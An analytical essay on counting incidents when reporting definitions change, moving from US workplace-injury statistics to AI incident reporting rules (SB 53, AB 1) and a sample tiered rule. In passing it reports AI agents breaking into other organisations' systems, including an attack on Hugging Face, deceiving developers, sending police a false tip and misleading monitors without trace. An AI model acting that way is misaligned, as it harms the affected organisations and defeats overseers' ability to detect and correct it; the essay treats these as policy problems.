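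If a full recount is impossible, dual coding a sample, which means classifying each event under both the old and new definitions, can measure the difference. When the US rules for recording workplace injuries and illnesses changed in 2002, some employers could have kept both kinds of log for a year, which would have settled much of the later argument about the change. Wiatrowski explains that employers followed only the new rules throughout 2002, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics had no second set of data. Its notice, *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data*, warns readers not to compare 2002 with earlier years. Dual coding assumes that the coders apply both definitions as ordinary record-keepers would, and that the sample resembles the years to which the analyst applies the result. It fails if the mix of events changes, because the new definition may then cover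 a different share of them.

### A jump on the right date

An analyst without dual-coded data can look for a jump in the series at the date of the change. The usual model is:

yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ

Here yₜ is the count or rate in year t, T is the year of the change, and Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The slope before the change is b, the jump at T is c, and the change in slope afterwards is d. A new definition should mainly affect c, whereas safer equipment or training tends to spread gradually and so affect d.

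*Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law on occupational injury and disease reporting in Türkiye* estimated that the law immediately raised recorded injuries by 584 per 100,000 workers above the previous trend. A safety law is unlikely to have suddenly made work that much more dangerous, so better reporting is the more likely explanation. The rate then kept climbing by about 258 a year until 2019, but a change in slope doesn't prove that safety has changed, because employers may take years to learn a reporting rule.

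The jump test assumes that nothing else important happened on the same date, and it needs enough data on both sides to establish the trend. Friedman and Forst had 12 yearly totals, but their 83 per cent estimate depends on a slope determined by only three of them. The slope's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.05 per cent a year to a rise of 2.05 per cent. If injuries had already been falling by 3.05 per cent a year, the count would have dropped by almost 2 million without any rule change, leaving only about 18 per cent of the decline to explain.

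They also seem to have misdated the new definition. They reasoned that it applied to injuries from 2001, because employers submitted those early in 2002. A blogger who appears to have worked for OSHA objected in *Injury and Illness Data* (2009) that employers had logged the 2001 injuries on the old form, under the old rule. Wiatrowski's account supports the blogger. Its yearly counts show that recorded cases had already fallen to 5.2 million in 2001, so about 1.6 million of the 2.4 million decline came before the new definition. A trend line that steepens at 2001 could still reflect a rule that began in 2002, since the steeper part would start with the fall from 2001 to 2002. But the count also fell by 7.7 per cent in 2001, under the old rule, compared with about 10 per cent in 2002.

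A rough calculation gives a much smaller effect. If the count would have fallen by 3.1 per cent in 2002 anyway, as it did in a typical year of the late 1990s, the new definition removed about 350,000 cases that year, or 15 per cent of the whole decline.

The blogger also argues that a single change of definition should lower the count only once, but the injury rate kept falling. It fell by 22 per cent between 1996 and 2001, under the old rule, and by 24.5 per cent between 2002 and 2007, under the new one. The number of injuries had dropped to 2.5 million by 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026). Friedman and Forst were right that the 2002 change broke the series, but the new definition can't account for more than about a third of the decline they studied. Their figure of 83 per cent could be right only if the 1995 change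 also made employers report far fewer injuries.

### Events just below the cutoff

If people adjust their records of events to avoid reporting them, too many events will fall just below the cutoff and too few just above it. Suppose a company must report losses of $10,000 or more, and its internal files show 31 losses between $8,000 and $9,000, 42 between $9,000 and $10,000, and 10 between $10,000 and $11,000. A smooth decline would give something like 31, 28 and 25, so about 14 or 15 losses that should have been reported were probably recorded as less than $10,000.

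This test assumes that events would otherwise be spread smoothly across the cutoff, which may be false if a common repair costs $9,500. It also requires records of events that nobody had to report, because a public file that starts at $10,000 could show a shortage of events just above the cutoff but not an excess just below it.

Cutoffs based on treatment allow a similar check. At a 2008 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, Robert McLellan, a past president of the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine, said employers pressed doctors to keep injuries out of the log, with some asking for adhesive strips instead of stitches, or for "exercise" instead of physical therapy. He was relaying members' anecdotes and did not know how common the practice was. An analyst could compare how clinics treat similar cuts that happened at work and at home. Unusually frequent use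 of strips for the work injuries would be a warning sign.

Baruch Fellner, a lawyer speaking for the US Chamber of Commerce, told the same hearing that OSHA's audits had found employers' records to be about 95 per cent accurate. Those audits compared injury logs with workers' medical records. They could catch an employer who left a stitched cut off the log, but not one who had persuaded the doctor to use strips instead of stitches, because the log and the medical record would then agree.

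### Deaths, emergency rooms and Europe

Deaths are harder to relabel than sprains, though the Iran casualty count shows that it can be done. Friedman and Forst found that workplace deaths fell by only 8.3 per cent between 1992 and 2003, less than a quarter of the fall in recorded injuries. This supports their argument if deaths and injuries normally rise and fall together. They may not, because better gloves prevent cuts but don't prevent fatal lorry crashes. Deaths are also too rare in many fields to show a trend.

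Independent sources can fill that gap. American emergency departments treated an estimated 3.3 million work injuries in 1996, 3.6 million in 1998 and 3.4 million in 2003, so the hospital count barely changed while the employers' count fell steeply. This is Friedman and Forst's best evidence, because hospitals don't use OSHA's rules to count injuries. But employment grew through the 1990s, so a flat count means a somewhat lower rate. Emergency departments also see mainly acute injuries, while many of the cases in employers' logs go to a family doctor or company clinic.

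John Ruser, who used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury programme, used other sources to reach the opposite conclusion. He told Paduda (2018), in *Workers’ comp claims, OSHA reportables, and why both are dropping*, that the official injury rate had fallen almost exactly in step with insurance claims for lost pay, and also in step with injuries in Europe. By 2014 the American rate for injuries causing at least three days off work was 54 per cent of its 1998 level. The nearest equivalent for 15 EU countries was 49 per cent.

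The European comparison is the stronger of the two, since OSHA's rules can't have lowered injury rates in Europe. Insurance claims are less independent than they look, because a worker who hides an injury from their employer appears in neither record. However, the European figures start only in 1998, three years after the first change in trend that Friedman and Forst found. Work probably became safer over the longer period, but how much safer it became in the mid-1990s is uncertain.

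Two incomplete lists can also show how many cases both have missed. The method, called capture–recapture, uses the formula:

N = A × B ÷ M

The estimated number of cases is N = A × B / M, where A and B are the lengths of the two lists and M is the number of cases on both. If an employers' log has 600 injuries, an insurer's file has 500, and 400 appear in both, the estimate is 750. Boden and Ozonoff (2008) cite a Dutch study in which researchers used this method and concluded that employers had reported only 35.6 per cent of workplace injuries to the government.

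Capture–recapture assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. If it does, as with injuries and insurance claims, the estimate is too low. Poor matching makes it too high. Ruser told Congress that insurers file claims by company while the Bureau's survey covers single workplaces, so analysts may fail to recognise the same injury in both. If they miss 40 of the 400 matches, the estimate rises from 750 to 833. To study a trend, an analyst has to repeat the estimate for several different years and assume that the errors stay about the same.

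### From 100 reports to 60

The last step is to divide the number of incidents by exposure. This assumes that the denominator measures opportunities for the harm in question and that its definition has stayed the same.

Suppose an AI developer reports 100 incidents one year, adopts a narrower definition, and reports 60 the next. When the first year's reports are recoded, only 55 per cent of the incidents meet the new definition. Under the old definition, the second year would have had about 109 incidents (60 ÷ 0.55), while use of the product grew by 50 per cent.

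| What the analyst compares | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 60 ÷ 100 | −40% |
| Like-for-like counts | 109 ÷ 100 | +9% |
| Like-for-like rates | 109 ÷ 150 | −27% |

The arithmetic is right in every row. A charity that helps people harmed by the product should plan for 9 per cent more of them. A customer deciding whether to use the product should care more about the 27 per cent fall. The 40 per cent fall in the published total is no use to either, and dividing that total by use without correcting the definition would be even worse, because it would show a fall of 60 per cent.

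The precision of the result depends on how many reports are dual-coded. If the coders checked only 40 of the 100 reports and found that 22 qualified, the true share could plausibly be between 43 and 67 per cent. The like-for-like count would then be between 90 and 140, so incidents could have risen or fallen, though the rate would still have fallen by 7 to 40 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the new definition only removes events. If the old definition would have excluded 5 of the 60, the like-for-like count is 55 ÷ 0.55 = 100, and the rise disappears.

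### Which methods work for AI?

Public databases of AI incidents allow some of these checks. Their editors publish at least some rule changes, and most of the underlying news stories survive, so two teams could code the same stories under the old and new rules. The yearly summaries due from California, New York and Illinois won't allow this comparison, because they needn't describe individual events. Tests for clustering need a measured loss, which few AI incidents have.

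Even in automated driving, the best-documented field, deaths are still too few for most purposes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in severe crashes. Automated vehicles in the United States drove perhaps 187 million miles in 2025.

Automated vehicles offer a rare independent check on the news-based databases, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and their yearly mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID) month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow news coverage barely raised the correlation.

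They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The two sources agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. A search for sudden shifts found five in the official reports and three in the AIID, and only two of the dates matched. The AIID never had more than four such incidents in a month, and reporters ignore most minor collisions, so this is a hard test for a news database. The AIID might track serious crashes better, but a jump in its monthly count is poor evidence of a change in the number of collisions.

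### The denominator problem

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that without a measure of exposure, nobody can tell whether a rise in reported AI harm reflects worse systems, wider use or better reporting. Santoro is too generous in treating automated vehicles as the one field where the problem is largely solved, because the national regulator refuses to collect mileage data. The situation is certainly worse in other fields, where no public body counts how many job applications AI screens or how many deepfakes people make.

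The developers of chatbots and agents have detailed usage records but publish only selected figures. An analyst with full access to those records would still have to decide which unit of use to count. Santoro gives three options for AI in hospitals: each model output, each decision a clinician makes in response to an output, and each patient visit during which an AI system is running. One hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same number of harms can give a much lower rate per output than per visit.

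AI agents make the choice harder, because one request can now start hours of work. Suppose the developer in the example above receives 10 per cent fewer requests than the year before, because each one starts more work, while its number of users has grown by 50 per cent and total hours of agent work have tripled.

| Denominator | Change in exposure | Change in like-for-like rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | −10% | +21% |
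| Users | +50% | −27% |
| Hours of agent work | +200% | −64% |

A developer free to choose the denominator could report either a deterioration or a large improvement. The best denominator depends on the harm. The number of conversations works well for bad advice from a chatbot, because each conversation is an opportunity to give it. For an agent that deletes files, the number of actions it takes while it has permission to delete would be better than any denominator in the table. The number of users makes sense for harm that builds up in one person over months, such as emotional dependence.

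For some harms, OpenAI has measured how common warning signs are among its users instead of relying on incident reports. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning and 0.07 per cent showed signs of psychosis or mania. The latter is around 560,000 of about 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Press attention can't inflate such a figure directly, and the denominator is known. But OpenAI calls its numbers rough estimates, and only OpenAI can repeat the measurement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 per cent cut in unsatisfactory responses, and OpenAI itself defined "unsatisfactory", changed the model and counted the results.

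### Estimates of AI incident rates

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest attempt to calculate an incident rate. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI. The paper combines AIID entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents with generative and frontier AI. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew 3.8 times and the usage index 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

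Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation without one or two of the data series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, so no single series drives the result. This check doesn't rule out a bias that most of the series share, such as incidents becoming less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, which they suspect is happening. They also accept that their incident index mixes actual harm with banned accounts and unproven lawsuits, and that three yearly points can't establish a trend. The ratio also leaves out severity, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more serious.

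One correction by Trout and colleagues shows how a company's policy can distort this kind of data. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable, and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80 per cent of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. The researchers were sensible to exclude them, because including them would have made 2024 look far worse and 2025 look like a great improvement.

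The size of the fall depends heavily on which two figures Trout and colleagues compare. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell 91 per cent in two years, as incidents roughly doubled and spending grew 25 times. The only comparison that takes both figures from one company shows a much smaller fall. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell about 12 per cent. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was catching more violations because it had invested in detection. That may be true, but to check it, an outsider would need to know what share of violations OpenAI caught each year.

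Deepfakes have no obvious denominator, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools, measured by the stars users gave them on the software site GitHub. After adjusting for this and for public interest in deepfakes, they found a lasting rise in reported incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Stars reflect interest in a tool but don't measure how many deepfakes people make with it. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, which is a weaker claim than saying that risk rose.

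Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful chatbot responses about self-harm had become rarer per conversation, but they gave no estimate for any figure whose plausible range spanned more than a factor of 100. They labeled cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable", partly because attackers don't report failed attempts.

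## Where should an AI incident rule draw its lines?

How an incident rule is written determines how hard its totals will be to interpret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, and identifies seven choices that shape such a system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident counts, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report.

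The rule's goal affects most of the other choices. A regulator needs people to describe their own mistakes if it wants to learn from failures, and it needs grounds to punish companies if it wants to hold them accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the prospect of a fine makes people less candid. They suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems. A regulator can fine companies for failing to report without creating this conflict, but not for the events they report.

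### Harm, near misses and tests

A rule limited to actual harm is the easiest to enforce. A death or a $5 million loss leaves evidence that officials can check, whereas identifying a near miss means judging what might have happened. Few events qualify, so reporting takes little work and officials can read every report. A duty to report every near miss could also discourage companies from looking for them, since each one they found would add paperwork.

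But some harms are too serious to wait for, and a developer that detects the theft of a model's weights can't see what the thieves do next. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) would require action before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. There is a precedent in public health, where World Health Organization rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. A short list of named near misses, chosen in the same way, would bring in far fewer trivial reports than a general duty to report near misses.

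Counting everything a model does wrong in an internal test would discourage testing, and attackers could learn from the reports how to get past the model's safeguards. But several of the containment failures of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, began in tests, so a rule that excluded all tests would miss them. A sensible rule would count a model's actions in a test as an incident only if they had effects outside the test, such as breaking into a real bank rather than a simulated one.

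### Cutoffs

A single cutoff is simple to explain, and each additional tier creates another boundary for companies and officials to argue about. But a single cutoff leaves any event below it out of the record, while a tiered system records that event in a lower tier. Tiers also help officials find the important reports.

Suppose an office can study 300 reports a year. A narrow reporting rule brings in 20, of which 15 are important, and the office studies them all. A broad rule brings in 6,000, of which 60 are important. If the office picks 300 of these at random, it can expect to study only three important ones, so it learns less than it would under the narrow rule. If companies sort their reports into tiers, and a top tier of 300 contains 45 of the important ones, the office can study all 45 by studying that tier.

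Tiers can combine several measures of severity. Gomez and colleagues point to DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. Its thresholds include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and costs of more than €100,000. Using both a share and a number of users helps with companies of different sizes, because 100,000 people are 0.0125 per cent of a chatbot's 800 million users but may be all of a small company's.

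A fixed money cutoff is useful because everybody knows the figure. Indexing it to inflation requires a yearly calculation, and no price index exists for damage done by AI. Even so, using a general consumer price index would be better than leaving the figure unchanged for 20 years and then doubling it, as the Pentagon did. Cutoffs based on deaths or hours of disruption need no indexing.

### Who classifies, and who can read the reports

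The developer has the logs and can classify an event quickly without disclosing its secrets. But it also has the most to lose if the event is labeled serious. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that AI developers are the first to see most dangers but have the least incentive to report them. An outside classifier has no such stake, but it needs technical staff and depends on the developer for the facts. The two can split the work, with the developer reporting what happened and the regulator choosing the category.

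A regulator depends less on the developer when others also report incidents. Wei and Heim describe an American record that captured an estimated 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and airliners. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the total and added information to another 7 per cent. With AI, the additional reporter might be a cloud provider or a hacked company. Wei and Heim note that independent AI databases lack the industry and government support they would need to contribute much to learning.

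Secrecy keeps technical details from attackers, and confidential aviation reporting shows that protecting reporters can bring in information that would otherwise stay hidden. But other developers can't fix a fault they haven't heard of, and outsiders can't check a secret classification. Publishing the date, kind and severity of each event, while withholding the method until developers have fixed the weakness, would meet most of the concerns on both sides, which a yearly total alone would not do.

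### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how a more elaborate set of criteria would work on real cases. Their framework decides which incidents need an international response, so it is stricter than a rule for reporting to one regulator. It asks eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may exclude military uses?
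3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates at once, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, they are assessed as a group.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does the harm reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
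6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". For each of ten documented incidents, the team asked which question would have triggered a response, and on what evidence. They then varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to find where the result changed.

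Five incidents escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as Chinese-linked hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. The discarded cases were also serious. One was an alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Another concerned Israeli military targeting systems, which fell under the military exclusion. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework discarded that case because the AI had offered a chance to detect the danger but had not helped cause it.

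Classification failed in three places, the first of which was causation. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, but Gomez and colleagues found this unanswerable for a single deepfake or a single conversation with a troubled user. Grouping the cases under question 4 let them assess the whole pattern.

Near misses were also difficult. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored only 2 or 3, but an attacker could have caused harm at level 4 or 5. Question 8 triggered an alert for this case.

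The third problem was that the severity scale has no way to combine scores from different categories. When the team used the scale's numerical descriptions, the mass of sexualised images made with Grok and the psychological harm linked to chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. The team still recorded both as escalating on severity. Those results therefore seem to rest on the assessors' judgement that the combined harm was severe, and another team might have judged differently.

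The authors trace missed incidents to four patterns in current rules:

| Pattern | Example from current law | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for confirmed harm when the danger is already clear | SB 53's condition for stolen weights | Immediate reports for a few named events |
| Judging each event alone | SB 53's "single incident" | Grouping events with the same cause, as DORA requires |
| Legal tests that developers can't measure | "Serious harm to a person's health" in the EU AI Act | Several measurable, graduated cutoffs |
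| Looking for separate events when the harm is continuous | Both laws | Monitoring how common the harm is |

The first pattern is well supported, although Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53's clause on model weights as also covering property damage, which the enacted clause doesn't. The third shows why vague and precise cutoffs can both fail. A developer can't easily tell when harm to health becomes "serious". A $1 billion cutoff is easier to apply, but it would exclude a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users, because the damage falls far short of that amount.

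The proposal for the fourth pattern is "tolerance-based monitoring", which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. For chatbots, developers would first agree on categories, because OpenAI measures signs of psychosis and suicidal thinking while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", and the two can't be added together. They would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, somebody would set the tolerances, so that a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a crossed threshold becomes reportable.

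This would record gradual harm, but a baseline can make existing harm look normal. If the tolerance for signs of psychosis or mania were 0.09 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a rise from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent to 0.08 per cent would trigger no alert, although it would affect 80,000 more people each week. The regulator would therefore need to publish the level as well as the alerts. Gomez and colleagues also warn that developers will set their own baselines if nobody agrees on definitions first.

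The team tested the framework on ten incidents but didn't run hundreds of minor failures through it, so the results can't show how many false alarms the framework would raise. The team finished before the July attack on Hugging Face, but the framework's question 3 would have escalated that attack immediately as a loss of developer control. Under SB 53's definition, by contrast, officials and lawyers were left arguing about one clause.

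### The attempt to rewrite SB 53

On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had not supported until the governor signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as behaviour that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

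The word "could" matters most in that wording because it would remove the need for injury or $1 billion of damage. The definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, but read literally it leaves out a model that deletes a company's files without exposing them, deceives its own developer or sends the police a false tip. It also describes what developers should look for. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover monitoring and stronger security as well as reporting. A separate clause would therefore still have to specify which findings go to the state.

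In September, near the end of the legislative session, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the narrower SB 53, thought choosing SB 53 had been a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

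The state published its recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the reporting recommendation as "Expand safety incident reporting" but gives no new definition or cutoff. Other recommendations include verified plans for shutting models down, a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency, and state baseline standards. Independent bodies would also test models throughout training and use, which could give outsiders a larger part in finding incidents.

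A more specific bill followed on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1, which would extend the definition of "critical safety incident" to the kinds of loss of control seen that summer. Developers would have to report within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers, and Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

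If AB 1's deadline had applied in July and had started when OpenAI's staff connected their alarm to the attack, it would have expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI made the attack public. The deadline therefore looks achievable for a conspicuous attack, but it will be harder to meet when engineers are still working out whether a model misled them or made a mistake. NHTSA dropped its one-day limit for car crashes partly because the agency often took no action for several days, and California should expect the same criticism unless somebody at Cal OES is ready to respond.

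In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues advise California to get several choices right at the start, including how to sort incident information, which companies the law covers, and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. They expect these early decisions to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The advice about sorting is good for AB 1 in particular, because a wider definition will send Cal OES more reports, and the benefit depends on whether officials can pick out the urgent ones.

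Some objections concern cost. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argued that large companies such as OpenAI could afford stricter rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI itself said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Cost is a serious objection to compulsory security measures and continuous monitoring, but less so to reporting a breakout that the company already knows about, which takes some staff time and legal advice.

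Industry also objects to reporting. A 2025 California bill on AI in critical infrastructure included an incident reporting system, and opponents led by the trade group TechNet fought it. A California Assembly committee analysis concluded that removing the system appeared to have met their main concern. Companies may fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than the paperwork. If so, a shorter form won't end their opposition.

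A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead vary the burden by company size. According to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents, but only larger companies would need audits and only the largest would need continuous outside assessment. The bill leaves it to others to classify the incidents.

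Other critics think the proposals are too narrow. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. A rule that applies only to the largest developers wouldn't cover such an attack. But there may be nobody in control of an open model after its release, so a duty on developers alone wouldn't be enough. People who run agents, and people whose systems are damaged by agents, would also need somewhere to report.

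In *RTFB*, a commentary on the December bills, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1 but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems first. Changing a law harms the incident record only if the change comes after the law takes effect and the law does not provide for it.

### A rule written out

The following rule is an illustration, and its figures are invented. It would apply to frontier developers, with a voluntary channel for everyone else.

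*AI Incident Rule, version 1.0, in force from 1 January 2028*

| Clause | Text | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Counting unit | Events with the same cause within 12 months form one incident. The report also gives the number of events, organisations and people affected. | A series of frauds or images that never qualifies because each one is small |
| 2. Tier 1 | Send a short notice within 24 hours and a full report within 15 days of a death or serious injury, a loss of $100 million or more, the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights, or a model's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems. The last two count without any harm. | SB 53's injury condition, and hurried reports that contain mistakes |
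| 3. Tier 2 | Report within 15 days a loss of $1 million or more, any other unauthorised action by a model outside the developer's systems, or a model's deception of its developer. | A single high cutoff below which everything disappears |
| 4. Tier 3 | Send quarterly totals of other near misses by kind, with agreed measures of gradual harm. A measure that passes the regulator's tolerance becomes a Tier 2 incident. | Trivial reports that bury serious ones, and harm with no clear beginning |
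| 5. Tests | Leave out behaviour that a test set out to provoke, if its effects stayed inside the test. | Companies testing less, and real breakouts passing as tests |
| 6. Prices | Money cutoffs rise each January with consumer prices. | Years of drift followed by a sudden jump |
| 7. Classification | The developer proposes a tier and the regulator decides. Each year an auditor reclassifies a random sample of logged events, including unreported ones, without seeing the first label. | Developers choosing their own labels, or keeping losses just below a cutoff |
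| 8. Publication | Within 30 days the regulator publishes the date, kind, tier and size of each Tier 1 and Tier 2 incident. It withholds technical details until developers have fixed the weakness, and states how many entries it has withheld entirely. | Totals that nobody can check, and reports that help attackers |
| 9. Exposure | Developers report conversations and agent actions each quarter, using definitions that the regulator sets. | Companies picking the denominator that flatters them |
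| 10. Changes | The regulator announces changes six months ahead and gives each version a number. For the first 12 months, developers report anything that meets either version, and the regulator classifies it under both. | Breaks in the series that nobody can measure afterwards |

Clause 10 makes developers report under both versions because classifying only the events that meet the new one would miss whatever the change removed. Every published total would carry its version number, and the regulator would keep a public log like this one:

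| Version | In force | Change | Tier 2 total in the first year, old version | Tier 2 total in the first year, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2028 | First version | – | 61 |
| 1.1 | January 2029 | Money cutoffs raised by 3 per cent | 71 | 70 |
| 2.0 | January 2030 | Unauthorised posts on public websites move to Tier 3 | 80 | 52 |

A reader who compared the published totals for 2029 and 2030 would see Tier 2 incidents fall 26 per cent, from 70 to 52. According to the log, they rose 14 per cent under version 1.1, from 70 to 80, and 28 incidents moved to Tier 3. The log also records why the regulator made the change.

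Under this rule the attack on Hugging Face would be in Tier 1, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would be in Tier 2. The disused German wiki is harder to place, because taking over an abandoned website could count as entering another organisation's systems. Tier 1 has no minimum damage for such entries, so a model that guessed the password to an empty test page would be in the same tier as one that took control of a company's server. This is a drawback of a trigger that doesn't require harm, and a later version could add an exception once the regulator had seen enough cases.

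The audits in clause 7 would be expensive, would give outsiders access to sensitive logs, and would find only events that the developer had logged. If a model misleads its monitors and leaves no trace, the incident will go unrecorded under any definition. Better monitoring, which OpenAI asked California to require, would do more to find such cases than adding another tier.
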